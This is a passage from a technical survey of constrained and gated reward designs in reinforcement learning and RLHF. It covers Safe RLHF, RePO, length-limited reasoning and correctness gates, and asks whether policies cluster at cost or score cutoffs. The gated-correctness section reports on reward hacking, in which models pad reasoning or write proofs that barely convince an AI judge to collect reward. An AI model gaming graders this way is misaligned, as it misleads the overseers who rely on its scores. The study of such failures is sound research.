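| Hopper | 22.6 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 23.2 | 12.1 |
| Swimmer | 30.5 | 24.7 | 4.8 | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| *Navigation* | | | | | |
| CarButton | 25.8 | 32.7 | 23.4 | 34.8 | 24.2 |
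| CarGoal | 26.8 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 25.2 |
| PointButton | 24.1 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 28.9 | 24.3 |
| PointGoal | 22.0 | 25.1 | 23.7 | 24.8 | 24.6 |

The two ordinary Lagrangian methods finished within 2 units of the limit in 13 of 18 cases. This is good evidence for hugging, because a Lagrangian multiplier can only discourage cost, so the reward must have pushed the cost up to the limit.

The other methods' results depend much more on the task. CSPO and EPO finished within 2 units of the limit on every navigation task. On the five locomotion tasks, EPO finished well below the limit every time and CSPO did so on four. Violations on locomotion tasks tend to be sudden and large, so Belouadah and colleagues used a much stronger correction for CSPO there, which may have pushed its policies further below the limit. C-TRPO finished over the limit on three of the four navigation tasks and below it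 on all five locomotion tasks.

### Crossing the limit

Policies with final costs near 25 may still have been changing. The table summarises the last 100 of 500 training epochs (an epoch is one batch of experience and the updates that follow it), so a cost that swings between 15 and 35 could appear as 25.

Belouadah and colleagues also counted violations, or epochs whose average cost was over the limit, and measured how long the policy took to get back under it. On the Ant task, PPO-Lagrangian finished at a cost of 24.3 but had 122 violations and took 14 epochs on average to recover. On HalfCheetah, it finished at 24.6 with 110 violations and an average recovery of 26 epochs. Recoveries this long suggest slow swings in cost, like those in the invented example, rather than random variation between batches.

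Stooke and colleagues' PID method had shorter recoveries than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks, but more violations on seven. This is what one would expect from a cost that stays close to the limit. Each epoch's average comes from a finite number of episodes, so a policy whose true average cost was exactly at the limit of 25 would appear to violate it in roughly half of its epochs. Counting violations therefore penalises a method for tracking the limit closely. The size of the excess is more informative, and PID's final cost was within 2 units of the limit on seven tasks.

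A comparison in *Saute RL* (2022) was less favourable to the PID method, finding no significant difference from TRPO-Lagrangian even after considerable tuning.

### Stopping short

A policy can also settle with much of its cost limit unused. One cause is a Lagrange multiplier that starts too high. If the limit is 25, the average cost can be at most 25 below it but may be far more than that above it, so the multiplier can rise much faster than it can fall. Belouadah and colleagues varied the starting value and found that a large one often made PPO-Lagrangian too cautious, while a small one could cause long violations or oscillation. Their own method was less sensitive, but a starting value of 0.1 still left it persistently under the limit, with lower reward.

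Fan and colleagues tried to correct this tendency. They point out that most methods check only whether a policy satisfies the limit, so the training rule doesn't distinguish a policy just inside the limit from one far inside it. Their method splits each update into two parts. The first raises reward without changing cost, at least for small steps. The second moves the cost towards the limit from either side, more strongly when the gap is larger.

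Fan and colleagues tested their method against CRPO and ESPO on SafetyPointGoal1, a navigation task. CRPO switches between improving reward and reducing cost, depending on whether the policy is within the cost limit. ESPO combines the gradients of reward and cost according to how much they conflict. Fan and colleagues' method kept its cost near the limit and earned the most reward, while CRPO and ESPO both settled well below the limit.

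The experiment shows that two published methods can leave usable budget unused. It is much weaker evidence of where policies end up in general, and Fan and colleagues caution that one task does not establish an ordering across environments. They also did not include an ordinary Lagrangian method. On the PointGoal task in Belouadah and colleagues' comparison, PPO-Lagrangian finished at 22.0 and PID Lagrangian at 25.1, so a stronger baseline might have left a smaller gap.

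The new method's result is also problematic as evidence for hugging, because the method's second component raises the cost of any policy below the limit, whether or not doing so earns more reward. The proof that the cost converges to d assumes exact gradients but does not require the limit to bind. The method would therefore raise the cost to the limit even on a task where the best policy has a cost of 10. Its final cost reflects the training rule, whereas PPO-Lagrangian's reflects the incentive from the reward.

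### Single episodes

The final costs above are averages, so they do not show what share of episodes exceed the limit. *Saute RL* comes closest to showing this, by reporting the distribution of episode costs during training on a Car Goal task. TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 16.65, a 90% quantile of 51 and a 99% quantile of 64, so at least one episode in ten had a cost at least three times the mean. The same was true of PID Lagrangian, with a mean of 13.72 and quantiles of 48 and 83.

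This is enough to bound the share of episodes over the limit. If the limit was 25, TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost was well below it, but at least 10% of episodes still exceeded it. The share can't be more than about 56%, because costs are never negative and a higher share would push the mean above 16.65. The range is wide, but even 10% is high if a single bad episode matters.

The Lagrangian methods also did little to improve the worst episodes. A policy trained with no limit had a mean of 19.88 and quantiles of 52 and 68. TRPO-Lagrangian lowered the mean by 16% but the 90% quantile by only 2%. The paper's proposed method, which aims to keep every episode within its budget, had a mean of 0.22 and a 99% quantile of zero.

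### Is unused budget wasted?

Fan and colleagues treat the gap between a policy's cost and its limit as reward the policy could still recover, provided reward and cost increase in the same direction. They use the size of this gap as their main diagnostic and believe earlier work on safe reinforcement learning had not explicitly reported it.

Ray and colleagues prefer constraints to weighted sums because safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost "no longer makes the system meaningfully or usefully safer". If the cost limit is set at that point, a policy that finishes with a cost of 15 under a limit of 25 has given up reward without becoming meaningfully safer.

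Suppose a city lets a delivery robot use a shared road for up to 25 minutes a day and charges a large fee beyond that. If the robot's clock is accurate and its use of the road does no other harm, the best policy should use all 25 minutes, because every unused minute is a lost chance to deliver something. But if each minute on the road carries the same small risk of hitting a cyclist, 15 minutes is safer than 25, and the limit is only the most risk someone decided to accept.

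Safety Gym is closer to the second case. Each unit of cost is one more unsafe step, and the 25th is no different from the others. Elsewhere in the same paper, Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the average cost over all of training, not just the cost above the limit, because equal amounts of cost typically carry equal risk. By their rules, if two policies both satisfy the limit and earn the same reward, the one with less cost during training is better.

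In the 2026 results, policies that finish closer to the cost limit don't always earn more reward, so distance from the limit is a poor guide to how good a policy is. On Ant, the five methods in the table mostly follow the expected pattern of higher returns closer to the limit. EPO used 13.9 units of cost and earned a return of 2,755, C-TRPO used 18.0 and earned 3,043, and CSPO used 24.5 and earned 3,232. But on Hopper, CSPO earned the highest return of the five, 1,692, at a cost of 7.1, while PPO-Lagrangian used 22.6 and earned 607. CSPO was also the best of the five on Swimmer, at a cost of 4.8. Because the comparisons are between different algorithms, and returns on some tasks vary widely between runs, they don't isolate the effect of using more budget. They also don't contradict the boundary theorem, since a better policy may exist at the limit.

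Researchers also have a reason to favor policies that finish close to the limit. Belouadah and colleagues highlight the best return among methods whose average cost satisfies the limit, which makes the comparison itself a kind of reward gate. With a limit of 25, a method that finishes at 25.5 counts as a failure however much reward it earns, so anyone tuning for such a benchmark will tend to choose settings that finish just under 25.

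The simulator counts the cost exactly. If a learned model estimates the cost instead and tends to put it too low, a policy that appears to finish at the limit is actually over it, and some of the budget that seems unused protects against that error. Stooke and colleagues note that constraints in practice may already include a safety margin, in which case a small overshoot may be acceptable and a policy that finishes exactly at the limit still has the whole margin left.

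## Does every output sit at the cutoff, or only the average?

A binding limit on an average puts only the average at the limit, so very safe outputs can make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. A language model answers two prompts, and a learned cost model scores how harmful each answer is, with anything above 0 counting as unsafe. The answers have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies an average limit of 0 even though one answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

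In the control tasks, costs could not go below zero, so a low average limited the share of bad episodes. A learned cost can be negative, and then a low average does not limit that share, because one answer at −100 offsets twenty answers at +5.

### Which outputs end up unsafe

An invented example shows how the best policy uses this freedom. Half of a model's prompts are ordinary health questions and half are requests for help with something harmful. The model has two possible answers to each.

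| Prompt | Answer | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health question | Detailed | 5 | −4 |
| Health question | Cautious | 4 | −10 |
| Harmful request | Full help | 6 | 5 |
| Harmful request | Refusal | 0 | −8 |

If the model always gives the detailed answer and full help, its average reward is 5.5 and its average cost is 0.5, slightly over a limit of 0. It can get back under the limit in two ways. Refusing a harmful request lowers the cost by 13 and the reward by 6, so the model loses 0.46 reward per unit of cost removed. Giving a cautious answer to a health question lowers the cost by 6 and the reward by 1, so it loses only 0.17 reward per unit.

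The best policy therefore helps with every harmful request and gives the cautious answer to one health question in six. Its average reward is 5.42 and its average cost is 0, exactly at the limit, but the individual costs are −10, −4 and 5, and half of all outputs are unsafe. The policy is also needlessly cautious on some health questions, which were never dangerous. If the limit of 0 applied to every output, the best policy would give detailed health answers and refuse all harmful requests, for an average reward of 2.5.

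The Lagrange multiplier on the average limit is 0.17, the lower of the two multipliers, and it applies to every prompt. Training therefore lowers cost where doing so loses the least reward. Harmful requests are often where it loses the most, because a refusal gives the user nothing they asked for.

### When the average is the right target

If the designer cares only about the average, it does no harm for high-scoring outputs to make up for low-scoring ones. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) addresses a problem of this kind. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It presents the method mentioned earlier, which finds the point beyond which a higher training score stops making a model better and holds the model there.

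Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. The reward came from two automatic scores. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the line a person wrote. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts the two lines in the same category, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise. They used the average of six other automatic measures of wording and variety in place of human ratings.

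For each score, the researchers found the proxy point, the value beyond which the evaluation measure fell. Because the two scores are correlated, the best pair of values differs from the two proxy points, so the researchers also fitted a surface to the results and took its peak as the best pair. Targets that accounted for the correlation worked better than targets found one score at a time.

The constrained runs used targets of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, and each score had its own Lagrange multiplier. The table shows three versions.

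| What training maximises | Limit on each average score | Where the scores ended |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the reference policy | At least the target | At or above both targets, with intent still rising |
| Closeness to the reference policy | Exactly the target | Approximately at both targets |
| Both scores | At most the target | Below both targets |

In the first two versions, the objective is to avoid drifting from the reference policy, so a score above its target has no value. The "exactly" version holds scores to their targets more firmly because its multipliers can become negative and push a score back down. It did slightly better than the "at least" version on the evaluation measure, and both beat ordinary training with fixed weights. The "at most" version did worse than these two, and in one example run its scores swung widely, much like the costs in the control tasks.

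Moskovitz and colleagues also moved the targets. With targets 10% lower, the evaluation measure rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With targets 10% higher, training pushed the scores past the point where they were useful, and the results were again worse. Staying at the cutoff worked best here because the researchers had measured where the cutoff should be.

Each reply scores 0 or 1 on intent, so no single reply sits at the intent target. An average of 0.48 means that about 48% of replies match the person's intent. Targeting the average still makes sense here, because the turning point was itself a property of the model's average. The experiment is also narrow, because Moskovitz and colleagues chose the evaluation measure so that over-optimisation would appear, and they say they did not intend it to model human preferences.

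### Limiting average harm

Average limits are harder to defend when the score measures harm. The best-known design is *Safe RLHF*, in which Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They first write down the goal as a limit on every output:

maximise E[R(y)] subject to C(y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response

"Safe RLHF" describes a limit on the cost of every response as hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so it limits the average instead, E[C(y)] ≤ d, where C is the learned cost. The limit d was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two. The lower limit works as a margin to control how often the model gives harmful responses.

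In this design, a cost of 0 marks the boundary between harmless and harmful responses. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses for harm and labelled each response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. The cost model learned from both the comparisons and the labels, and the labels trained it to score harmful responses above 0 and harmless ones below. On test data, the sign of the cost agreed with the labels for 95.6% of responses in the first round and about 85% in the later two.

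Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its responses to an evaluation set harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds of training. These human judgments are better evidence than a low score from the cost model would be. But each new round also brought a new cost model and new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the result doesn't show how much the limit itself contributed.

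Dai and colleagues also compared the first round with a fixed weighted sum of reward and cost, trying seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4's comparisons. They report that by the third round the model was safe enough that training mostly kept harm at its existing level. A limit on the average is meant to do this, but once the average is low enough, it also stops pushing the model to reduce the unsafe responses that remain.

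Later methods keep the two learned scores and change the rest. Chittepu and colleagues describe SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that Safe RLHF lacks.

### Penalising each unsafe output

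Peng and colleagues return to a limit on every output. Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so every safe output has a cost of 0 and unsafe outputs keep their original costs. In the two-answer example, the costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, and the average rises from −2.5 to 2.5.

The new average is never negative, and it equals zero only if every output is safe. A limit on each output therefore becomes a limit on an average, which reinforcement learning can handle:

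maximise E[R(y) − λ · max(C(y), 0)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula λ is not an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, because the usual theory requires some policy strictly inside the limit, and no policy can bring the average of max(C, 0) below zero. So λ only goes up, growing after each batch in proportion to the average excess cost until it reaches a ceiling of 15 for one model and 80 for the other. Some unsafe outputs can remain when λ is finite, and a language model gives at least a little probability to almost any response. Peng and colleagues aim for safety on nearly all prompts.

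In practice, the algorithm splits each batch by the sign of the cost. It trains only for helpfulness on safe responses and for (reward − λ · cost)/(1 + λ) on unsafe ones.

To show the problem with limiting only the average cost, Peng and colleagues chose three sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost started above, close to and below the limit of 0. On the set that started below the limit, nearly half of the responses were still unsafe, and Safe RLHF did not make the model safer. In the last steps of training, about a third of each batch of 128 responses remained unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. These results are averages over five runs.

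They then tested finished models built from Alpaca-7B and the smaller Llama3.2-3B. The comparison includes SACPO, which trains directly on preference data, first for helpfulness and then for safety, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of unsafe responses, converted from their safety rates.

| Method | Average cost | Unsafe, by cost model | Unsafe, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness reward |
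|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alpaca-7B* | | | | |
| Before safety training | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% | |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% | −0.19 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% | +1.01 |
| *Llama3.2-3B* | | | | |
| Before safety training | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% | |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% | −1.20 |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% | +2.90 |
| RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% | +0.16 |

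RePO had the fewest unsafe responses on both models, according to both judges. But the cost model in the third column also supplied the training signal for RePO and Safe RLHF, so any of its errors that training may have exploited would also affect these results. On Alpaca-7B, it ranks Safe RLHF as safer than SACPO, while GPT-4o gives the opposite ranking.

GPT-4o is more independent, but it mostly judged answers to other prompts, from four collections of unsafe and controversial instructions. The gap between 3.9% and 28.0% therefore reflects a change in both the judge and most of the prompts. GPT-4o's instructions also called for higher scores for answers that followed the user's request, so its safety scores partly measure helpfulness. No people rated safety in this comparison.

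RePO differs from Safe RLHF in more than its use of max(C, 0), although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that term alone. On Alpaca-7B, they used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released, which had its own training settings. On Llama3.2-3B, they trained both models, but they multiplied RePO's reward signal by 0.05 and its cost signal by 1, and the settings they list for Safe RLHF include no such scaling. This heavier weight on cost may explain some of RePO's advantage.

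The Safe RLHF results also don't fit the theory that a policy uses all the cost it is allowed. The released model's average cost on the test prompts was −12.50, far below the training limit of 0. It lost helpfulness and still gave unsafe answers 9.4% of the time, so a policy can produce unsafe outputs even when its average cost is well below the limit. The Llama3.2-3B run has a simple explanation, which is that Peng and colleagues never let λ fall below 1, so training kept penalizing cost even after the average met the limit.

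RePO's outputs had an average cost of −13.85, so as a whole they did not gather at the cutoff of 0. RePO's penalty caps the reward for safety at that cutoff, so the best outputs should gather there if helpfulness rises smoothly with cost. One possible reason they didn't is that answers to harmful requests are either refusals or full compliance, with little in between. In support of this, Dai and colleagues found that their cost model separated responses into two clusters. A smaller group of RePO's outputs could still be at the cutoff, since an average can't rule that out.

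### The case for keeping the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a penalty that switches on only above the limit, but they apply it to the average:

maximise E[R(y)] − λ · max(E[C(y)] − d, 0)

Suppose the limit is 0 and two responses have costs of −10 and +5. RePO raises negative costs to zero before averaging, so its penalty is 2.5λ. Pandit and colleagues average first, so their penalty is zero. They chose the average on purpose. They argue that enforcing safety on each sample means constraining the worst case over every possible response, which leads to "brittle max-violation optimization".

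This is a fair objection to a strict limit on every output, but it applies less to RePO, which penalises the average excess over a batch rather than the largest. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which criticises Lagrangian methods for satisfying the constraint only on average across training steps and calls guarantees for each instance essential against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). RePO's penalty removes the averaging across training steps but still averages across outputs.

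What it gains is a fixed λ that needs no adjustment during training. The guarantee follows from one comparison. Let π̂ be the best policy under the penalty, V the amount by which its average cost exceeds the limit, and π* the best policy within the limit. Since π* pays no penalty,

E_π̂[R] − λ · V ≥ E_π*[R]

So π̂ earns at least as much reward as π*, and V is at most the difference in their rewards, divided by λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a λ of 100 keeps the overshoot to at most 0.1. The published theorem also allows negative rewards, down to −10 in this case, so the difference and the overshoot can both be twice as large. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ that they do not derive from the bound.

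The penalty does not prevent compensation. In the health-question example, any fixed λ above 0.17 gives the policy described earlier, which helps with every harmful request.

Their new cost model makes more difference to this problem. They criticise Safe RLHF's cost model for relying on pairwise comparisons. Five responses to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the comparisons can push a harmless response's cost above 0 because it is slightly worse than another harmless one. They also found that the model reacted to words such as "dangerous" regardless of context, giving an unsafe score of 0.80 to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith. Their replacement learns only from safe and unsafe labels and produces a score between 0 and 1.

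A score with a floor at 0 limits how much a safe output can offset an unsafe one. If the average must stay at or below 0.1, at most 20% of outputs can score 0.5 or more. Safe RLHF's costs have no floor because they are roughly log-odds of harm. A cost of −5 corresponds to a probability of harm of about 0.7%, and a cost of −10 to less than 0.01%. Moving a response from −5 to −10 therefore makes almost no difference to safety, but in the average it offsets a response at +5, which is more than 99% likely to be harmful.

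Converting the costs in the invented example into probabilities changes the best policy. With a limit of 0.05 on the average probability of harm, cautious health answers now barely lower that average, so the model gives the detailed answer every time. It refuses about 92% of harmful requests, and about 4% of all its outputs are unsafe, down from half. The average probability of harm is still exactly at the limit.

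Pandit and colleagues report that human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method changes both the cost model and the penalty, so this figure alone can't show which change helped, or whether an average limit is safer than a limit on each output.

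## What happens when each output must clear a cutoff to be paid?

When a gate applies to each output, safe outputs can't make up for unsafe ones. If raising the gate score lowers the gated reward, the theory predicts that passing outputs will gather just above the cutoff. Histograms of gate scores before and after training would show whether they do. Researchers who train language models with gates usually study other questions, such as whether accuracy suffers, so they tend to report averages, and most of the evidence is indirect.

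### Floors on evidence and reasoning

The gate that Zhang and Stadie use against leaks of later facts also creates an incentive to list fewer facts. Each reply lists dated facts and then reasons from them, and a group of 12 replies can earn the reward for accuracy only if none of them contains a leak. Suppose each fact has an independent 1% chance of leaking. The group then has a 38% chance of containing no leaks if each reply lists eight facts, and a 62% chance if each lists four.

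When one version of the reward had no term for the number of facts or the length of the reasoning, the larger of the two models went from listing 7–9 facts per reply to 3–5, and its reasoning shrank from over 150 words to 60–80. Zhang and Stadie call this "template collapse" and describe it as the policy converging on a fixed, minimal number of facts. They mention it only in passing, while describing how their design developed. There was no cutoff on the number of facts at that point, so this is not an example of threshold hugging, but it does show the downward pressure that could make replies cluster just above a cutoff.

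The final version of the reward adds floors. It multiplies the reward for accuracy by

min(facts/8, 1) × min(words/120, 1)

and by a third factor that rises with the share of listed facts that the reasoning cites. A reply with four facts keeps half its reward, and a reply with twelve earns no more than one with eight. Each factor is therefore a reward cap. Since a ninth fact adds a risk of leaking and no direct reward, the theory predicts a pile at eight.

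Zhang and Stadie report that the number of facts and the length of the reasoning then stayed within one standard deviation of the starting model's in all six training runs. This rules out the earlier collapse but not a pile at eight facts, because the starting model's median was already 7–9. A pile at 120 words would be easier to spot, because the starting model typically wrote 150–170 words. Zhang and Stadie deliberately set the floor lower so that it would affect only replies with unusually thin reasoning. Even so, a drop from 160 words to 120 could fall within one standard deviation, so any pile at either floor is only an inference.

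The same version also introduced a KL penalty, so the floors may have done less of the work than the before-and-after comparison suggests.

A cutoff on the number of facts can miss whether they are true. In a published example, the question asks for a ranking of five energy companies by their future share returns. The trained model lists a revenue figure and a share-price change for each company, ten facts in all, and cites every one. It lists Occidental Petroleum's revenue as up 10% year on year in the third quarter of 2019, while the unmodified model's answer has it down 14%. At least one of these figures is false, but each counts as one fact.

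For leaks, Zhang and Stadie do publish a distribution over individual replies. On 100 questions about shares, the smaller model gave 73 leak-free replies before training and 85 after. The larger model went from 46 to 84. After training, each of the smaller model's replies either had no leaks or had a leak rate above 5%, well past the cutoff.

This gap could be a by-product of shorter lists. A reply with ten dated facts can have a leak rate of 0% or 10%, but nothing in between, and a reply needs at least 20 facts for one leak to come to 5% or less. In the energy example, the unmodified model listed 20 facts and the trained model listed 10. If other replies shrank in the same way, the band between 0 and 5% would empty even if each fact were as likely to leak as before.

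### Limits on length

A program can count tokens exactly, so a length limit is a cleaner cutoff than most. It also matters commercially, because reasoning models write out long working before they answer and each token costs money.

In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retrained three reasoning models on 2,470 competition maths problems. They cut each output off at a limit of 4,000, 3,000 or 2,000 tokens, then gave a reward of 1 if the remaining text contained a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The prompt stated the limit.

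This reward gives no bonus for finishing early, so the limit should affect length only on problems where longer working helps. Even on those problems, the best policy would aim below the limit, because it can't control its length perfectly. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a correct answer is 50% plus one percentage point for every 100 tokens the model aims to write, and its length varies around this target with a standard deviation of 400 tokens. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the best target is about 3,180, roughly two standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 2,000, it is about 1,230. An average length well below the limit can therefore still be a response to the limit, and in this example halving the limit should shorten outputs by nearly 2,000 tokens.

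The table gives the average lengths that Hou and colleagues measured on an easier set of problems (MATH-500) and a harder one (AIME 2024). At test time, the models could write up to 32,768 tokens.

| Model | Problems | Before | Limit 4,000 | Limit 3,000 | Limit 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 5,560 | 2,709 | 2,557 | 2,356 |
| | AIME 2024 | 15,484 | 8,301 | 7,968 | 7,574 |
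| DeepScaleR-1.5B | MATH-500 | 3,084 | 2,212 | 1,991 | 1,880 |
| | AIME 2024 | 9,463 | 6,366 | 5,809 | 5,528 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 4,289 | 2,552 | 2,341 | 2,133 |
| | AIME 2024 | 13,822 | 8,787 | 8,308 | 8,232 |

One result looks like threshold hugging, with DeepScaleR averaging 1,880 tokens on MATH-500 under a limit of 2,000. But under a limit of 4,000 it averages 2,212, only 332 more. Across the three models, halving the limit shortened outputs by 13–16% on the easier problems and 6–13% on the harder ones, so average length did not track the limit closely.

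Outputs could still pile up just under the limit even when the average is far above it. If the limit is 2,000 tokens, and 90% of outputs stop at 1,900 while the other 10% run to 20,000, the average is 3,710. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether outputs piled up this way, and their averages can't show whether they did.

Hou and colleagues note that the models often ran past their training limit on difficult problems, although such long outputs never earned a reward. They take this as a sign that training did not damage the models' ability to reason at length. The reward itself may be another cause. An attempt that would finish at 4,100 tokens and one that would finish at 20,000 both earn zero, so training does not favour the shorter one. The training method learns by comparing 16 attempts at the same problem. If all 16 run over the limit, they all earn zero and the method has no difference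 to learn from. The hardest problems may therefore have had little effect on the model.

Lowering the limit in stages also led to shorter outputs than training directly with the final limit. When R1-Distill trained with a limit of 2,000 from the start, its outputs averaged 4,650 tokens over four test sets. When it trained with limits of 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000, they averaged 3,574. Both runs ended with the same reward, and so the same best policy, which means at least one of them stopped well short of it. These averages also depend on how Hou and colleagues chose the final models. Among the saved versions that lost no more than 10% of the original accuracy on a validation set, they kept the one with the shortest outputs.

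Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a different length limit in each prompt and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two ways. One rewarded it for matching the stated length exactly, and the other only for staying within it. Only the second is relevant to threshold hugging, because the first produces outputs near the target by design. Accuracy rose smoothly with reasoning length, so one would expect a model trained the second way to use most of its allowance on hard problems. This is an inference from the trade-off, not a measurement showing that outputs cluster just under the limit.

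NAVER, the Korean company behind the HyperCLOVA models, used the two rewards in sequence. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), it trained with the exact reward for about 300 steps, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, and then with the maximum-length reward for about 100 steps to shorten the reasoning where possible. If the final model's output lengths clustered at the limit, the cause would be hard to identify, because the first stage is meant to move outputs there and the cluster could be left over from it.

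*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes an experiment that added a length reward with both a lower and an upper cutoff. The added reward was 1 if the output landed within a set distance of its token budget and 0 otherwise. The researchers narrowed that distance from 600 tokens to 100 over the first 1,000 of 1,300 training steps, so that the model could learn the task before the length requirement became strict. Accuracy stayed lower than with the original reward. With a budget of 500 tokens, the final version gives the same reward for any length between about 400 and 600. If longer reasoning helps, the best policy should settle near the upper cutoff of about 600.

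The same experiment suggests how a policy could settle near a cutoff. After training with the length reward, the model sometimes checked in its reasoning whether it was within the budget. A policy can aim for a cutoff only if it has some indication of its score. For length, the prompt states the limit and the model can roughly track how much it has written. A model whose safety score comes from a separate gate model has no such indication, so it has to learn by trial and error which kinds of answer pass.

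### Gates on correctness

When the gate is a yes-or-no check with an exact answer, such as whether a program passes its tests, every passing output scores 1, so passing scores can't cluster just above the cutoff. These gates are common, and studies of them show how a gate affects training but don't show hugging.

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, trained models on 105 competition maths problems whose final part usually asks for a proof. Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compared each attempt with a reference solution, judged whether it was correct and scored its reasoning from 1 to 5. The reward was

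0.6 + 0.4 · min(p/4, 1) if the answer was correct, and 0 otherwise

where p is the reasoning score. Tu and colleagues worried that without the gate a model could copy the statement it was supposed to prove, pad it with plausible steps and collect the points for reasoning. They tested two weaker designs, one that let wrong answers earn something (a soft gate) and one that simply added the two parts together.

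| Design | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a reasoning score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| No gate | 39.13% | 34.2% |

Tu and colleagues treat the last column as the rate of reward hacking, meaning how often a model collects reward without doing the task. The ordering fits their argument, but the accuracy differences are small. The test set has 46 problems, so the three models solved 21, 19 and 18. Three runs with the hard gate, differing only in their random seed, solved 20, 21 and 22. The comparison also favors the hard gate because the table shows its best result from the nine combinations of base reward and reasoning-score cap that Tu and colleagues tried with it. The soft gate's 41.30% beats three of those nine results.

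The 0.0% is also doubtful. Reasoning scores are whole numbers, so if no wrong answer scored 3 or more, every wrong answer scored at most 2. With 45.65% of answers correct, the average reasoning score could then be at most 3.37, but the paper reports 3.89, so the two figures can't describe the same set of responses. The 0.0% may follow from the design, because under a hard gate a wrong answer gets no reward for its reasoning, whatever its score.

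A yes-or-no verdict on a proof also differs from a yes-or-no unit test, because proofs vary in how complete they are and the judge has to decide how complete is enough. A policy could learn to write proofs that barely convince the judge, and each would score 1, the same as a much more complete proof.

Verma uses a smooth gate instead. In that reward, f measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer, from 0 to 1, and the behavioural terms enter with a weight of f · σ(f), where σ is the logistic function:

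reward = f + f · σ(f) · (behavioural terms)

The weight is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for one that is half right and 0.73 for a perfect one. The reward has no jump, so outputs should not pile up at any point. Verma reports that a plain sum did worse than the gated version, and that a gate with a constant weight did worst of the four altered designs. None of the four was a hard yes-or-no gate, so the case against hard gates rests on an argument about training signal. Verma also warns that any correctness gate fails when almost every answer is wrong, because the behavioural terms then add nothing to the reward and the model can't learn from them.

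### Comparing scores before and after training

To test for hugging, a developer needs the gate score of each output from the model before and after training, on the same prompts. The pass rate is not enough. A cluster of scores just above the cutoff is not enough either, because most of the model's passing outputs might already have been there before training.

One way to allow for this is to compare the trained policy with one that only fails less often. In the invented example with a cutoff of 0.7, 25 of 100 outputs passed before training, with 14 in the first band above the cutoff, 8 in the next and 3 in the highest. After training, 92 passed. If the passing outputs had kept the same proportions, the three bands would hold about 52, 29 and 11. They actually hold 84, 7 and 1. The higher pass rate doesn't account for the 32 extra outputs in the first band, so they are evidence of hugging.

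The ratio of "after" to "before" is 6 in the first band and 0.875 in the second, a fall by a factor of about 7. Under the formula for the best policy, the ratio should fall by exp(k · 0.1/β) from one band to the next, where k is the gated reward lost per unit of gate score and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 0.05, a factor of 7 gives k ≈ 1. A developer could also estimate k from how helpfulness changes with the safety score and compare the two estimates. If the ratio is flat above the cutoff, the gate is only filtering out outputs below it.

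This comparison would settle the question about the floors in Zhang and Stadie's design. The starting model's median was already about eight facts, so a cluster of replies at eight after training could be normal. The ratio would show whether replies with exactly eight facts had become more common relative to those with nine or ten.

Several things can create a pile without any pressure from the gated reward.

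- A judge that gives only a few distinct scores forces outputs into the same values. In H²R, the instructions cap the reasoning score at 3 whenever the answer is wrong, so a cluster of wrong answers at 3 would come from the instructions.
- Filtering can leave a sharp edge. Tu and colleagues discard responses longer than 2,048 tokens, and any histogram of the remaining lengths stops dead at that value.
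- Choosing among saved versions of a model by their gate score moves the distribution too, as when Hou and colleagues picked the version with the shortest outputs.
- A test that takes only the model's single most likely reply to each prompt, as Zhang and Stadie's does, hides the spread that the policy would show if it answered the same prompt many times.

Mixing prompts can also blur a real pile-up just above the cutoff, because the trade-off between the two scores differs from prompt to prompt. Grouping prompts by how much the two scores conflict before training, and plotting each group separately, helps with this.

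### Moving the cutoff

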